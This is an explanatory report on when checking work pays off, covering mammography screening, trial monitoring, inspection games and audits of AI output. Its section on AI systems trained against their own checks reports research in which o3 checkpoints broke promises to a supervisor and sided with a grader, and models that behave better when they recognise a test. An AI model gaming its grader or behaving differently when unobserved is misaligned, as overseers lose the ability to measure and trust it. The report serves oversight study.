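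Few remedies have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of images with many targets and telling people whether they had been right, but it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases with known answers did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

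Planted cases are still useful for measurement. Evans and colleagues suggest using them routinely to audit radiologists' performance. Every formula for the value of a check depends on d, and a manager can estimate it directly under real conditions by planting known faults among ordinary work. An estimate from a test session with many faults will usually be too high.

### Checking a machine's suggestion

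Clinicians increasingly read scans alongside an AI system's opinion, which makes them partly a check on the system. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It makes clinicians more likely to err on the same scans as the system.

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 45%.

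So even the best group let through more than half of the machine's mistakes, although they could usually rate a mammogram correctly. Using the 80% as the probability that they catch a mistake would overestimate the value of the check by a factor of two to four. The experiment was small and artificial, and radiologists who work with one system for years may learn when to distrust it, or they may come to trust it more. If the system is nearly always right, the low-prevalence effect suggests that its rare mistakes will be harder to notice than the frequent ones in an experiment.

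AI help can prevent more errors than it causes, so automation bias does not show that the help makes clinicians worse overall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI has been tested in randomised trials.

### A second reader where the risk is high

If a second radiologist finds few extra cancers, it makes sense to use one only where cancer is likely. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this on nearly 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of them, chosen at random, two radiologists read each mammogram in the usual way. For the other half, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth received each score. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

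*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, the trial's first report, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, sets out the case for this division. Earlier studies had found that double reading catches about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one for every 2,300 second readings. They had also found that 87–90% of the cancers detected at screening had a score of 10, which marks the top tenth of mammograms. If the extra cancers follow the same pattern, a second reading is at least 60 times as likely to catch one in a mammogram with a score of 10 as in one with a lower score. That estimate may be too high, because the extra cancers are probably harder to see than most. Among cancers that screening had missed and that appeared before the next appointment, only 45% had a score of 10. Even with that percentage,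 a second reading is about seven times as likely to catch an extra cancer in a mammogram with a score of 10.

The AI system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or more. The radiologists saw the score from the start, but they were told to read each image before switching on the marks, a sensible precaution against automation bias. They were also told to recall women for further tests if their risk was in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the system failed to process a mammogram, two readers examined it as usual.

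Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, give the results for detection and workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, add the *interval cancers*, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one or within two years:

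| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists made 44% fewer readings, down from about 2.1 per woman to 1.2, and found 29% more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms.

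ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could be chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI would raise interval cancers by more than 20%, and it showed that AI did not.

The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards (82 instead of 93, by ecancer's counts). If every extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Chance may explain some of the difference. The rest is probably due to cancers that would have taken longer to surface, and finding those early may save lives or may lead to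 treatment the women never needed. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of early tumour, which is reassuring. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from scaling the second reading to risk, because the AI group also had the marks and scores. In effect, the programme replaced most second radiologists with a different kind of check, whose misses may overlap less with a radiologist's. Consistent with this, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports another trial in which the programme found 4% more cancers (confidence interval 0% to 9%) when AI replaced one of two radiologists.

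Sorting the mammograms may also have helped. If 6 women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find, and 87% of those cancers score 10, then about 5% of the mammograms in the two-reader list show cancer, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 in the other list. Because of the low-prevalence effect, radiologists should find a larger share of the cancers in the two-reader list than they would in a mixed list. They should find a smaller share in the other list, but it contains few cancers. The trial did not test this explanation.

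The trial shows that a programme can safely cut checking where the probability of failure is low, at least with this AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists in one country. The failure cost is much the same for every woman, so how much checking each mammogram needs depends almost entirely on that probability. A screening programme can estimate it for each mammogram and later find out how accurate the estimates were, whereas bridge engineers have to guess it from a design's complexity. The score still isn't enough to decide whether to test or treat, which also depends on the thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer described.

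### Monitoring clinical trials

The organisers of a clinical trial send monitors to each participating hospital to verify that patients consented, that they received the right treatment and that the recorded data match their medical files. Comparing every entry with those files takes a lot of time and can distract monitors from more serious problems in how a hospital runs the trial.

In the German ADAMON project, researchers randomly assigned trial sites to extensive monitoring or to monitoring adapted to the trial's risks. One trial compared two ways of closing an opening in the small intestine. Its protocol, *Hand-suture versus stapling for closure of loop ileostomy*, describes the lighter, risk-adapted monitoring. The monitor trained staff at a first visit and stayed in touch by phone or email. On later visits, the monitor verified only core data, such as consent, eligibility, the treatment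 given, the main outcomes and serious adverse events.

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) compares the two approaches by how many patients' records had a serious problem when auditors examined them afterwards. Risk-adapted monitoring was not worse by more than a margin set in advance, although the extensively monitored sites had received about twice as many visits. In terms of the break-even rule, the additional visits cost c and removed few of the faults that mattered. As in the mammography trial, "not inferior" leaves room for a small loss of quality.

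These risk categories mostly reflect how badly a trial could harm its patients, which is closer to L than to p. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* looked back at 43 studies monitored in this way and found fewer problems in the high-risk ones, even though monitors visited them more often. One likely reason is that researchers plan dangerous trials more carefully and regulators watch them more closely. Monitoring cost an average of $166 per problem found, and few of the problems concerned patient safety. Frequent visits to high-risk trials can be right even when they find little, because each fault there can do far more harm. Assigning visits by the number of problems found per visit would therefore send monitors to the wrong trials.

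## When the producer reacts to being checked

The formulas so far use the same p whether or not anyone checks the work. But designers and contractors know that someone may check their work, and they can take more or less care as a result.

### When a check makes people careless

Suppose a designer can lower the chance of a fault in each drawing from 5% to 1% with $10 worth of extra effort. A faulty drawing that reaches the workshop costs the firm $10,000 and the designer $400 in lost bonus. Without a check, the extra effort saves the designer 4% of $400, or $16, on average, so it is worthwhile.

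The firm now pays a colleague $50 a drawing to find 90% of the faults and quietly correct them. Only a tenth of the designer's faults reach the workshop, so being careful saves the designer just $1.60. The designer stops being careful, and p rises to 5%.

The check reduces the firm's expected loss from $100 to $50 per drawing, so it saves only as much as it costs. The formula pdL gives a saving of $90 because it is calculated with p fixed at 1%. If the firm charged the designer about $234 for each fault the colleague finds, taking care would be worthwhile for the designer again, and the check would save the full $90.

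### The inspection game

Penalties can also stop people from cutting corners deliberately. Game theorists study this with the *inspection game*. Suppose the office buys drawings from a freelance designer who can save g = $10 by skipping a required calculation. An inspection costs the office c = $50 and always reveals the violation before it does harm, and the designer then loses b = $90. A violation that passes costs the office L = $10,000 on average. Each side has to decide without knowing what the other will do:

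| | Office inspects | Office does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Designer skips the calculation | Designer −$90, office −$50 | Designer +$10, office −$10,000 |
| Designer does the calculation | Designer $0, office −$50 | Designer $0, office $0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the office inspects every drawing, the designer does every calculation, and the office wastes $50 on each inspection. If it stops inspecting, the designer starts skipping calculations. The only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which both sides act at random, with probabilities such that neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

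Let v be the probability of a violation and q the probability of an inspection. The office is willing to vary its choice only if inspecting costs the same as not inspecting:

c = vL, so v = c/L

The designer is willing to do so only if violating pays the same as complying, which is zero:

(1 − q)g − qb = 0, so q = g/(g + b)

The designer therefore skips 0.5% of the calculations, and the office inspects 10% of the drawings. The violation rate, c/L, is also the break-even probability for a perfect check.

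If the failure cost L rises to $100,000, the office in the game still inspects 10% of the drawings, and the violation rate drops to 0.05%. Under the basic claim, the office should check more. The violation rate drops because a higher failure cost makes inspection worthwhile at a lower rate of violations. The inspection rate doesn't change because it depends only on what the designer stands to gain and lose. If the penalty b rises to $190, the office inspects only 5% of the drawings, and the violation rate stays at 0.5%.

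Strategic violations are mainly a problem in work that is otherwise too reliable to be worth checking. If the designer also makes honest mistakes in 2% of drawings, the office should inspect every drawing anyway, and the designer never gains by skipping calculations. If honest mistakes occur in only 0.2%, violations make up the other 0.3%. Training that eliminated the honest mistakes would leave the total at 0.5%, because violations would rise to replace them.

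Inspections that miss some violations have to be more frequent. If an inspection finds a violation with probability d, the equilibrium inspection rate is g/(d(g + b)) and the violation rate is c/(dL). With d at 50%, the inspection rate is 20% and the violation rate is 1%. If d is below 10%, even inspecting every drawing would not deter this designer.

### Is a strategic opponent like the weather?

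Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argues that treating an opponent's behaviour as a fixed risk is a basic mistake. Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella can use the forecast, because their decision doesn't change the chance of rain. A driver deciding whether to speed faces police who patrol more when people speed more. Tsebelis calls treating the police like the weather the *Robinson Crusoe fallacy*, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

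On this argument, a higher fine reduces speeding only at first. The police notice fewer speeders and cut their patrols, and speeding returns to its old level. Rewards for good behaviour fail in the same way. Reducing violations requires changing the inspector's payoffs, for example by making inspections cheaper. A manager may still want higher penalties, because they reduce the monitoring needed.

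Tsebelis finds indirect support in a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which concluded that the evidence was too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. This conclusion is poor evidence for the theory, since noisy data would lead to it even if penalties did deter crime.

In an exchange published as Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), Bianco argued that the model should be a repeated game. Ordeshook argued that two players are too few and that the original paper contains technical errors. Tsebelis defended his analysis. At least one of the original paper's general theorems is too strong. It states that a two-player game with no stable pair of fixed choices has exactly one mixed equilibrium, but listing one of the designer's options twice under different names creates infinitely many. This doesn't affect the result for games in which each player has two choices.

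Experiments partly support the theory. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play for money over 30 rounds. Half could steal from one another, and each faced an inspector who earned a reward for catching a theft. A successful theft gained 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. In theory, the higher punishment should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they don't reason as strategically as the theory assumes.

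In a later experiment with 200 participants, Rauhut (2015, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*) tested larger incentives for inspectors, which correspond to a higher L. They reduced theft, as the game predicts, but also increased inspections, which the game does not predict. So the violation rate does seem to fall when failures bring the inspector larger losses, but real inspectors also check more, as they should under the basic claim.

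*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models people who copy others who are doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles, but average crime over a cycle still equals the inspectors' break-even rate, whatever the penalty. In smaller populations, chance can eliminate one kind of behaviour. In simulations with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, moderate penalties were the least effective against crime. Crime nearly always died out when penalties were very high. It also died out when they were barely larger than the gain from crime, because inspection then became so common that every inspector ended up doing it.

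Penalties matter again in these results, but the results depend heavily on the assumption that people only copy one another. Under that assumption, a crime can never return once everyone stops committing it, but a real designer can think of skipping a calculation without seeing anyone else do it.

### Committing in advance

In equilibrium, the office does no better than if it inspected every drawing, which would cost $50 per drawing. It spends an average of $5 per drawing on inspections and loses another $45 to violations that pass. The designer gains nothing on average either.

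Now suppose that the office announces that it will inspect a random 11% of drawings, and that the designer believes it. Skipping a calculation then gains $10 with probability 89% and loses $90 with probability 11%, for an average loss of $1. The designer does every calculation:

| Policy | Inspections, per drawing | Violations that pass, per drawing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never inspect | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
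| Decide each time (equilibrium) | $5 | $45 | $50 |
| Inspect everything | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Commit to inspecting 11% | $5.50 | $0 | $5.50 |

Any rate above g/(g + b) is enough. A higher penalty now also helps, because it lowers the rate the office has to commit to.

Tsebelis argues that the equilibrium holds even if the police choose their patrol rate first, because a rate high enough to stop all violations would leave them wanting to patrol less. But that assumes they can change the rate later, which a commitment prevents. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, show that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first. They find that when both sides move at once, it holds only if the available choices are discrete and the changes in payoffs are small enough. For example, a designer who still came out ahead after being caught would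 never have a reason to do the calculation.

The office will be strongly tempted to abandon the commitment, because after 1,000 inspections it has spent $50,000 and found nothing. A manager who puts the observed violation rate of zero into the break-even rule will conclude that inspections are a waste and stop them, and the violations will start. The rule needs the p that would apply without inspections, which the office can't learn from its records while the policy is working. A contract that fixes the inspection rate, or an outside body that draws the sample, makes the commitment harder to abandon.

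Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this kind of commitment leadership and show that it applies naturally to inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover, while the other side keeps count of the visits. If the inspector can commit to the equilibrium strategy, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A contractor who knows that the year's last inspection is over no longer risks being caught that year, so selecting each item at random is safer than using a fixed quota that the contractor can count.

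The designer also has to know the inspection rate. A designer who has seen two inspections in 30 drawings might guess that the rate is 7% and start skipping calculations. Setting the rate high enough to allow for such mistakes is cheap here, since inspecting 20% of drawings costs only $10 per drawing.

### When spot checks are enough

Suppose that a share u of drawings comes from people whom penalties don't deter, perhaps because they are about to leave or can't pay, and that these people always skip the calculation. If the office inspects a share q of all drawings, high enough to deter everyone else, its average cost per drawing is

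qc + (1 − q)uL

This changes at a constant rate as q rises, so the office should either inspect just enough to deter the others or inspect everything. It should inspect everything when u > c/L, which is the break-even rule with u in place of p.

With u at 0.1%, inspecting 11% of the ordinary drawings costs an average of $14.40 per drawing, including the cost of violations that pass, compared with $50 for inspecting all of them. For the pressure vessel, where a faulty drawing costs $1,000,000, the 11% policy costs about $896 per drawing, while full inspection still costs $50. Spot checks are justified there only if deterrence is almost perfect, because even one undeterred designer in 10,000 would make them cost more than full inspection.

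Spot checks also take time to catch a persistent offender. At an inspection rate of 11%, about eight violations pass, on average, before the first is caught. That is tolerable for incorrect expense claims, but probably not for defective pressure vessels.

The more the producer gains by skipping the calculation, the more drawings the office has to inspect. If skipping it saved $1,000 instead of $10 and the penalty stayed at $90, the office would have to inspect 92% of the drawings. Random spot checks are therefore enough when the producer has more to lose than to gain and each violation does limited harm. Every item needs a check if one violation could be ruinous or the producer has little to lose.

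### AI systems trained against their own checks

Neither description fits AI systems well. Reading a finished answer doesn't change the model that wrote it, so p for that answer is fixed. A model in use has no fee or bonus to lose, but the company that sells it does, so the inspection game may describe the company better than the model.

Training is different. In *reinforcement learning*, a *grader*, often an automated program, scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is a check, and the process changes in response to it. If the grader misses some kinds of fault, training has no reason to remove them, and it may encourage them if they help an answer score well. Here is an invented example of a check that finds 90% of obvious faults and 10% of subtle ones:

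| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an obvious fault | 9% | 0.9% |
| Answers with a subtle fault | 1% | 3% |
| Faults the check finds | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| Faults the check misses | 1.8% | 2.8% |

The failure probability has fallen from 10% to 3.9%, and the check finds about a seventh as many faults as before. But more faults now get through, because the detection probability has dropped from 82% to 28%. This can happen without any intent on the model's part. To notice the change, the developer would need a second check that isn't used in training.

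A model could also learn to seek the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed.

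They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
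|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late. Before testing honesty, Højmark and colleagues had run 14 coding tests on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, developers or the law as training went on. This increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change, so the models had not simply become more responsive to every authority.

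To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority and checked whether the method could identify that authority. It mostly could, but in three of four tests a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The base model already leaned that way, which could explain the result. The o3 versions were also intermediate ones without safety training, so the percentages don't describe a model the public used.

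In inspection-game terms, the late version responds strongly to incentives. It broke few promises when it believed that the grader valued honesty, so a good grader could keep such a model honest for as long as it expects to be graded. Højmark and colleagues argue that the model would probably stop behaving well if it realised that nobody was monitoring it. That seems plausible, but the experiment changed only what the model believed the grader wanted, not whether the model expected to be graded.

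Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model treats a conflict between grader and user as a test and sides with the user for that reason, including one from the more recent GPT-5.5. Because they selected these examples, the examples don't show how often this happens. They also report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never referred to it.

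If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testing underestimates its failure probability. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and makes no mistakes in them, but gets 5% of everything else wrong, including real work. Testing will show a failure probability of 1%. A user whose break-even probability is 2% would skip the check, even though the 5% failure rate in real work justifies it.

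For AI systems, spot checks are therefore more useful for measurement than for deterrence. A random sample of real work, checked thoroughly after the model has finished it, gives an estimate of p that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests. If the model can't tell which items someone will check, it can't behave differently on them. The user can then put the estimate into the break-even rule, as with people whom penalties don't deter. The estimate is only as accurate as the check, and it may no longer hold after the next round of training, particularly if the developer trains the model on the results.

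## How often AI-generated work fails

AI systems have no single failure probability, because p depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete research tasks inside the company without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The table turns the reported success rates into failure rates:

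| Research task at OpenAI | Agent failed or needed help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs, August to October 2026 | 21% |
| Writing code that runs models for users, August to October 2026 | 75% |
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, October 2026 | 54% (77% in March) |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours, October 2026 | 65% (87% in March) |

These rates are only a rough guide to p. Answering an agent's sensible question counts as an intervention even if the work contains no fault, and work with a fault that nobody noticed may count as a success.

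OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Better models can therefore leave p unchanged, or even raise it. Suppose a new model cuts failures from 20% to 10% on short tasks and from 50% to 35% on long ones. If users then raise the share of long tasks from 20% to 70%, the overall failure rate rises from 26% to 27.5%. Users do seem to be delegating longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to agents. In about six months, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

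Models do worst where success is hard to define. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. One reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can score the answers, as in mathematics and coding. The failure probability p therefore tends to be low where checks take little effort, and the work that most needs checking is often the hardest to check.

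### Right once or right every time

A model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong on the next try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

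The probability of failure, p, is 2% to 4% for someone who needs one answer and higher for a job that needs several correct answers. If each answer has a 97% chance of being correct and errors are independent, ten answers will all be correct only 74% of the time.

All five models solved every group at least once, so they were capable but inconsistent. The gap between solving a group once and solving it reliably is much larger for weaker models. Kelly and colleagues compared 12 models, and each solved at least 98.5% of the groups at least once, but the least consistent solved only 18.6% reliably. A firm that sees a cheap model succeed on a few examples has therefore learned little about its failure probability, p.

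The test probably overstates failures on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so p should be lower for text-only questions.

### How reliability shortens the time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured this way, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not how long the model can work alone, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

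Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. But few people would hand over work that fails half the time without checking it. METR (2026) gives the formula for other levels of reliability. In this report's notation, a model with a 50% horizon of h fails a task that takes a person time t with probability

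p = 1/(1 + (h/t)^β)

where β measures how quickly failures increase with length. The longest task that keeps the failure probability down to p is then

t = h · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026, had about 12 hours and just over one hour. Those pairs of figures give a β of about 0.8 for GPT-5 and 0.6 for Opus 4.6, from which the other rows follow:

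| Failure probability, p | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 12 h |
| 20% | 25 min | just over 1 h |
| 10% | 9 min | 16 min |
| 5% | 4 min | 4 min |
| 1% | 30 s | 15 s |

The last row is not believable because it makes the newer model worse than GPT-5. METR found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and that those few failures flatten the whole fitted curve. When it counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell to nine hours. The GPT-5 figures also predate a correction that generally raised 80% horizons. The horizon therefore does drop between 50% and 80% success, but the size of the drop is uncertain, and the formula gives very little information about the 99% horizon.

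If the 80% horizon is still between an eleventh and a fifth of the 50% horizon, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% success rate on tasks of about two and a half to five hours. But METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or higher, because a failure would be serious and hard to spot.

Even the 50% time horizons are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Agents also score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when it is graded by automatic tests.

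*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models' reliability with people's on the same tasks, since people fail long tasks too. That is the right comparison for deciding who should do the work, but it doesn't help with deciding whether to check it, because a fault does the same harm whoever made it.

### How AI differs from a factory or a design office

Faulty AI-generated work can read as well as correct work. In a design office, a hurried drawing often looks hurried, so the reviewer knows where to look. In an account of GPT-5's uses in science, OpenAI warned that the model could invent plausible citations, mechanisms or proofs. A reviewer who judges such a text by its fluency has a very low detection probability, d, while one who looks up every citation should find nearly all the invented ones.

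The same fault can also appear in many outputs. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned 247 students about their own programs and graded them without a person present. Across 461 graded exercises, students filed 23 appeals, and 13 of these came from a single recurring error. Staff then corrected it for every affected student. (The appeals don't give the failure probability, because students had little reason to appeal against a grade that was too high.)

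When a mistake repeats across many outputs, one correction can fix them all, but the losses are also concentrated. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs with an average failure probability of 2%. If the faults are unrelated, between about 11 and 29 outputs will usually be faulty. If the only possible fault is a mistake in the instructions that ruins every output, there is a 98% chance that no outputs are faulty and a 2% chance that all 1,000 are. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but a small firm might not survive 1,000 failures at once.

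A factory can run the same machine for years, but AI models change every few months. METR added 14 models to its list of measurements between August 2025 and May 2026, including five successive versions of OpenAI's main line. A new version can change p completely for one task and not at all for another. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always complete, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three, more than 80% of the time on two, and never on the sixth. A record of Opus 4.5's failures would have been badly out of date for five of the six tasks. Updates can presumably also raise p for some tasks.

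Finally, there is far more output to check. Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models produce) in June 2026 as in November 2025. Tokens are only a loose measure of finished work, but if the amount of work also grew fiftyfold and p stayed the same, there would be 50 times as many faults, and a team that could previously review all the work could now review only 2% of it.

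### Estimating p with an audit

An organisation that uses AI can estimate p by thoroughly checking a random sample of its real work. It needs a clear definition of a fault and a separate sample for each type of task.

Suppose the design office uses an AI system for three tasks and audits 200 items of each. If x of n items are faulty, the observed rate is r = x/n. A 95% confidence interval for p, using a formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

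[r + z²/(2n) ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 6 faulty items out of 200, r is 0.03 and the interval is

(0.0396 ± 0.0255)/1.0192

or 1.4% to 6.4%. The three audits might give these results:

| Task | Faulty items in 200 | Estimate of p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts lists | 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| Revised drawings | 6 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Load calculations | 30 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |

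(The 3/n rule gives 1.5% for the parts lists, because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.)

The average over all 600 items is 6%, which describes none of the three tasks well. With a $50 check that finds 90% of faults and a failure cost of $10,000, the break-even probability is 0.56%. The office should check revised drawings and load calculations, since even the low ends of their intervals are above that. It is still unclear from the audit whether parts lists need checking. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 540 items without a fault to bring the upper bound on their failure rate down to 0.56%. Until then, the office should probably keep checking them. If someone records the results, those checks will also supply the missing data at little extra cost.

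The auditor makes mistakes too. If the audit finds a share d of the faults and wrongly flags a share f of the sound items, the observed rate is pd + (1 − p)f, so

p = (r − f)/(d − f)

For the revised drawings, with d at 80% and no false alarms, the estimate rises from 3% to 3.75%. A false-alarm rate of 1% would lower it to 2.5%. Such small errors matter most when p is low. METR makes the same point about measuring 99% reliability, which would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length. If 2% of those tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%. The office can estimate d by planting known faults in the sample.

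Repeated faults make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If the 200 drawings come in batches of m = 10, each batch produced from the same instructions, and faults within a batch have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the sample is worth only

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 200/5.5

or about 36 independent drawings. The interval for a 3% rate then widens to roughly 0.6% to 14%. Taking one drawing from each of 200 batches avoids this problem and costs no more to check.

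The office should repeat the audit whenever the model changes, someone rewrites the standing instructions, or someone connects a new tool. Suppose the next version gets 14 of 200 drawings wrong. The estimated error rate has risen from 3% to 7%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from slightly below zero to about 8 percentage points, so the rise could be due to chance. An audit of 200 drawings can reveal that a model has become much worse, but it can't show that the model is as good as the old one. Until the office has more data, it is safer to plan for 7%. Checking a small sample continuously between audits helps catch changes that nobody announced.

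### The dispute over high-reliability engineering

An audit estimates the probability of failure, p, only for work like the work it sampled. Bridge and aircraft engineers also predict how a system will behave in conditions it has not yet encountered. AI researchers disagree about whether the engineers' methods would work for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a capable person can.

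Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that adopting the usual safety practices of other engineering fields would be enough. Achiam also worries that AI could cause a catastrophe, but said that researchers with the same worry who rejected those practices had made "one of the dumbest mistakes" ever made by such a clever group. In 2022 Achiam asked for specifications hundreds of pages long that list particular behaviours and "acceptable error tolerances" for each area of use.

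This argument is strongest for well-defined work. Without a specification, nobody can say what counts as a fault, so nobody can estimate p or d. AI companies already write long specifications for their models and extend them as the models improve. Making a model 99.99% reliable at one narrow task would also be valuable in itself, even if it left other problems unsolved.

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes draws on about five years at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part had to do and in what conditions, understood it well enough to predict its performance, and compared those predictions with detailed measurements from many tests.

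An AGI that founded and ran a company would be valuable because nobody could write down in advance what it should do. Listing what it must not do would not solve this, because a system that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes however long the list is, and one that obeys the spirit would need only "Don't do bad things", not 300 pages. Nobody knows how to guarantee either kind of obedience.

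Byrnes's more important objection is that a system that is reliable in tests may not be reliable under other conditions. A car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track may fail constantly in cold rain. Developers can test an AGI only where a failure would do little harm, but it would eventually work where a failure could be irreversible. Extrapolating from one setting to the other requires a deep understanding of the system, which Byrnes's colleagues had of their sensor but nobody has of AI. Byrnes still considers the engineers' methods the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, and criticises AI companies for racing ahead without them.

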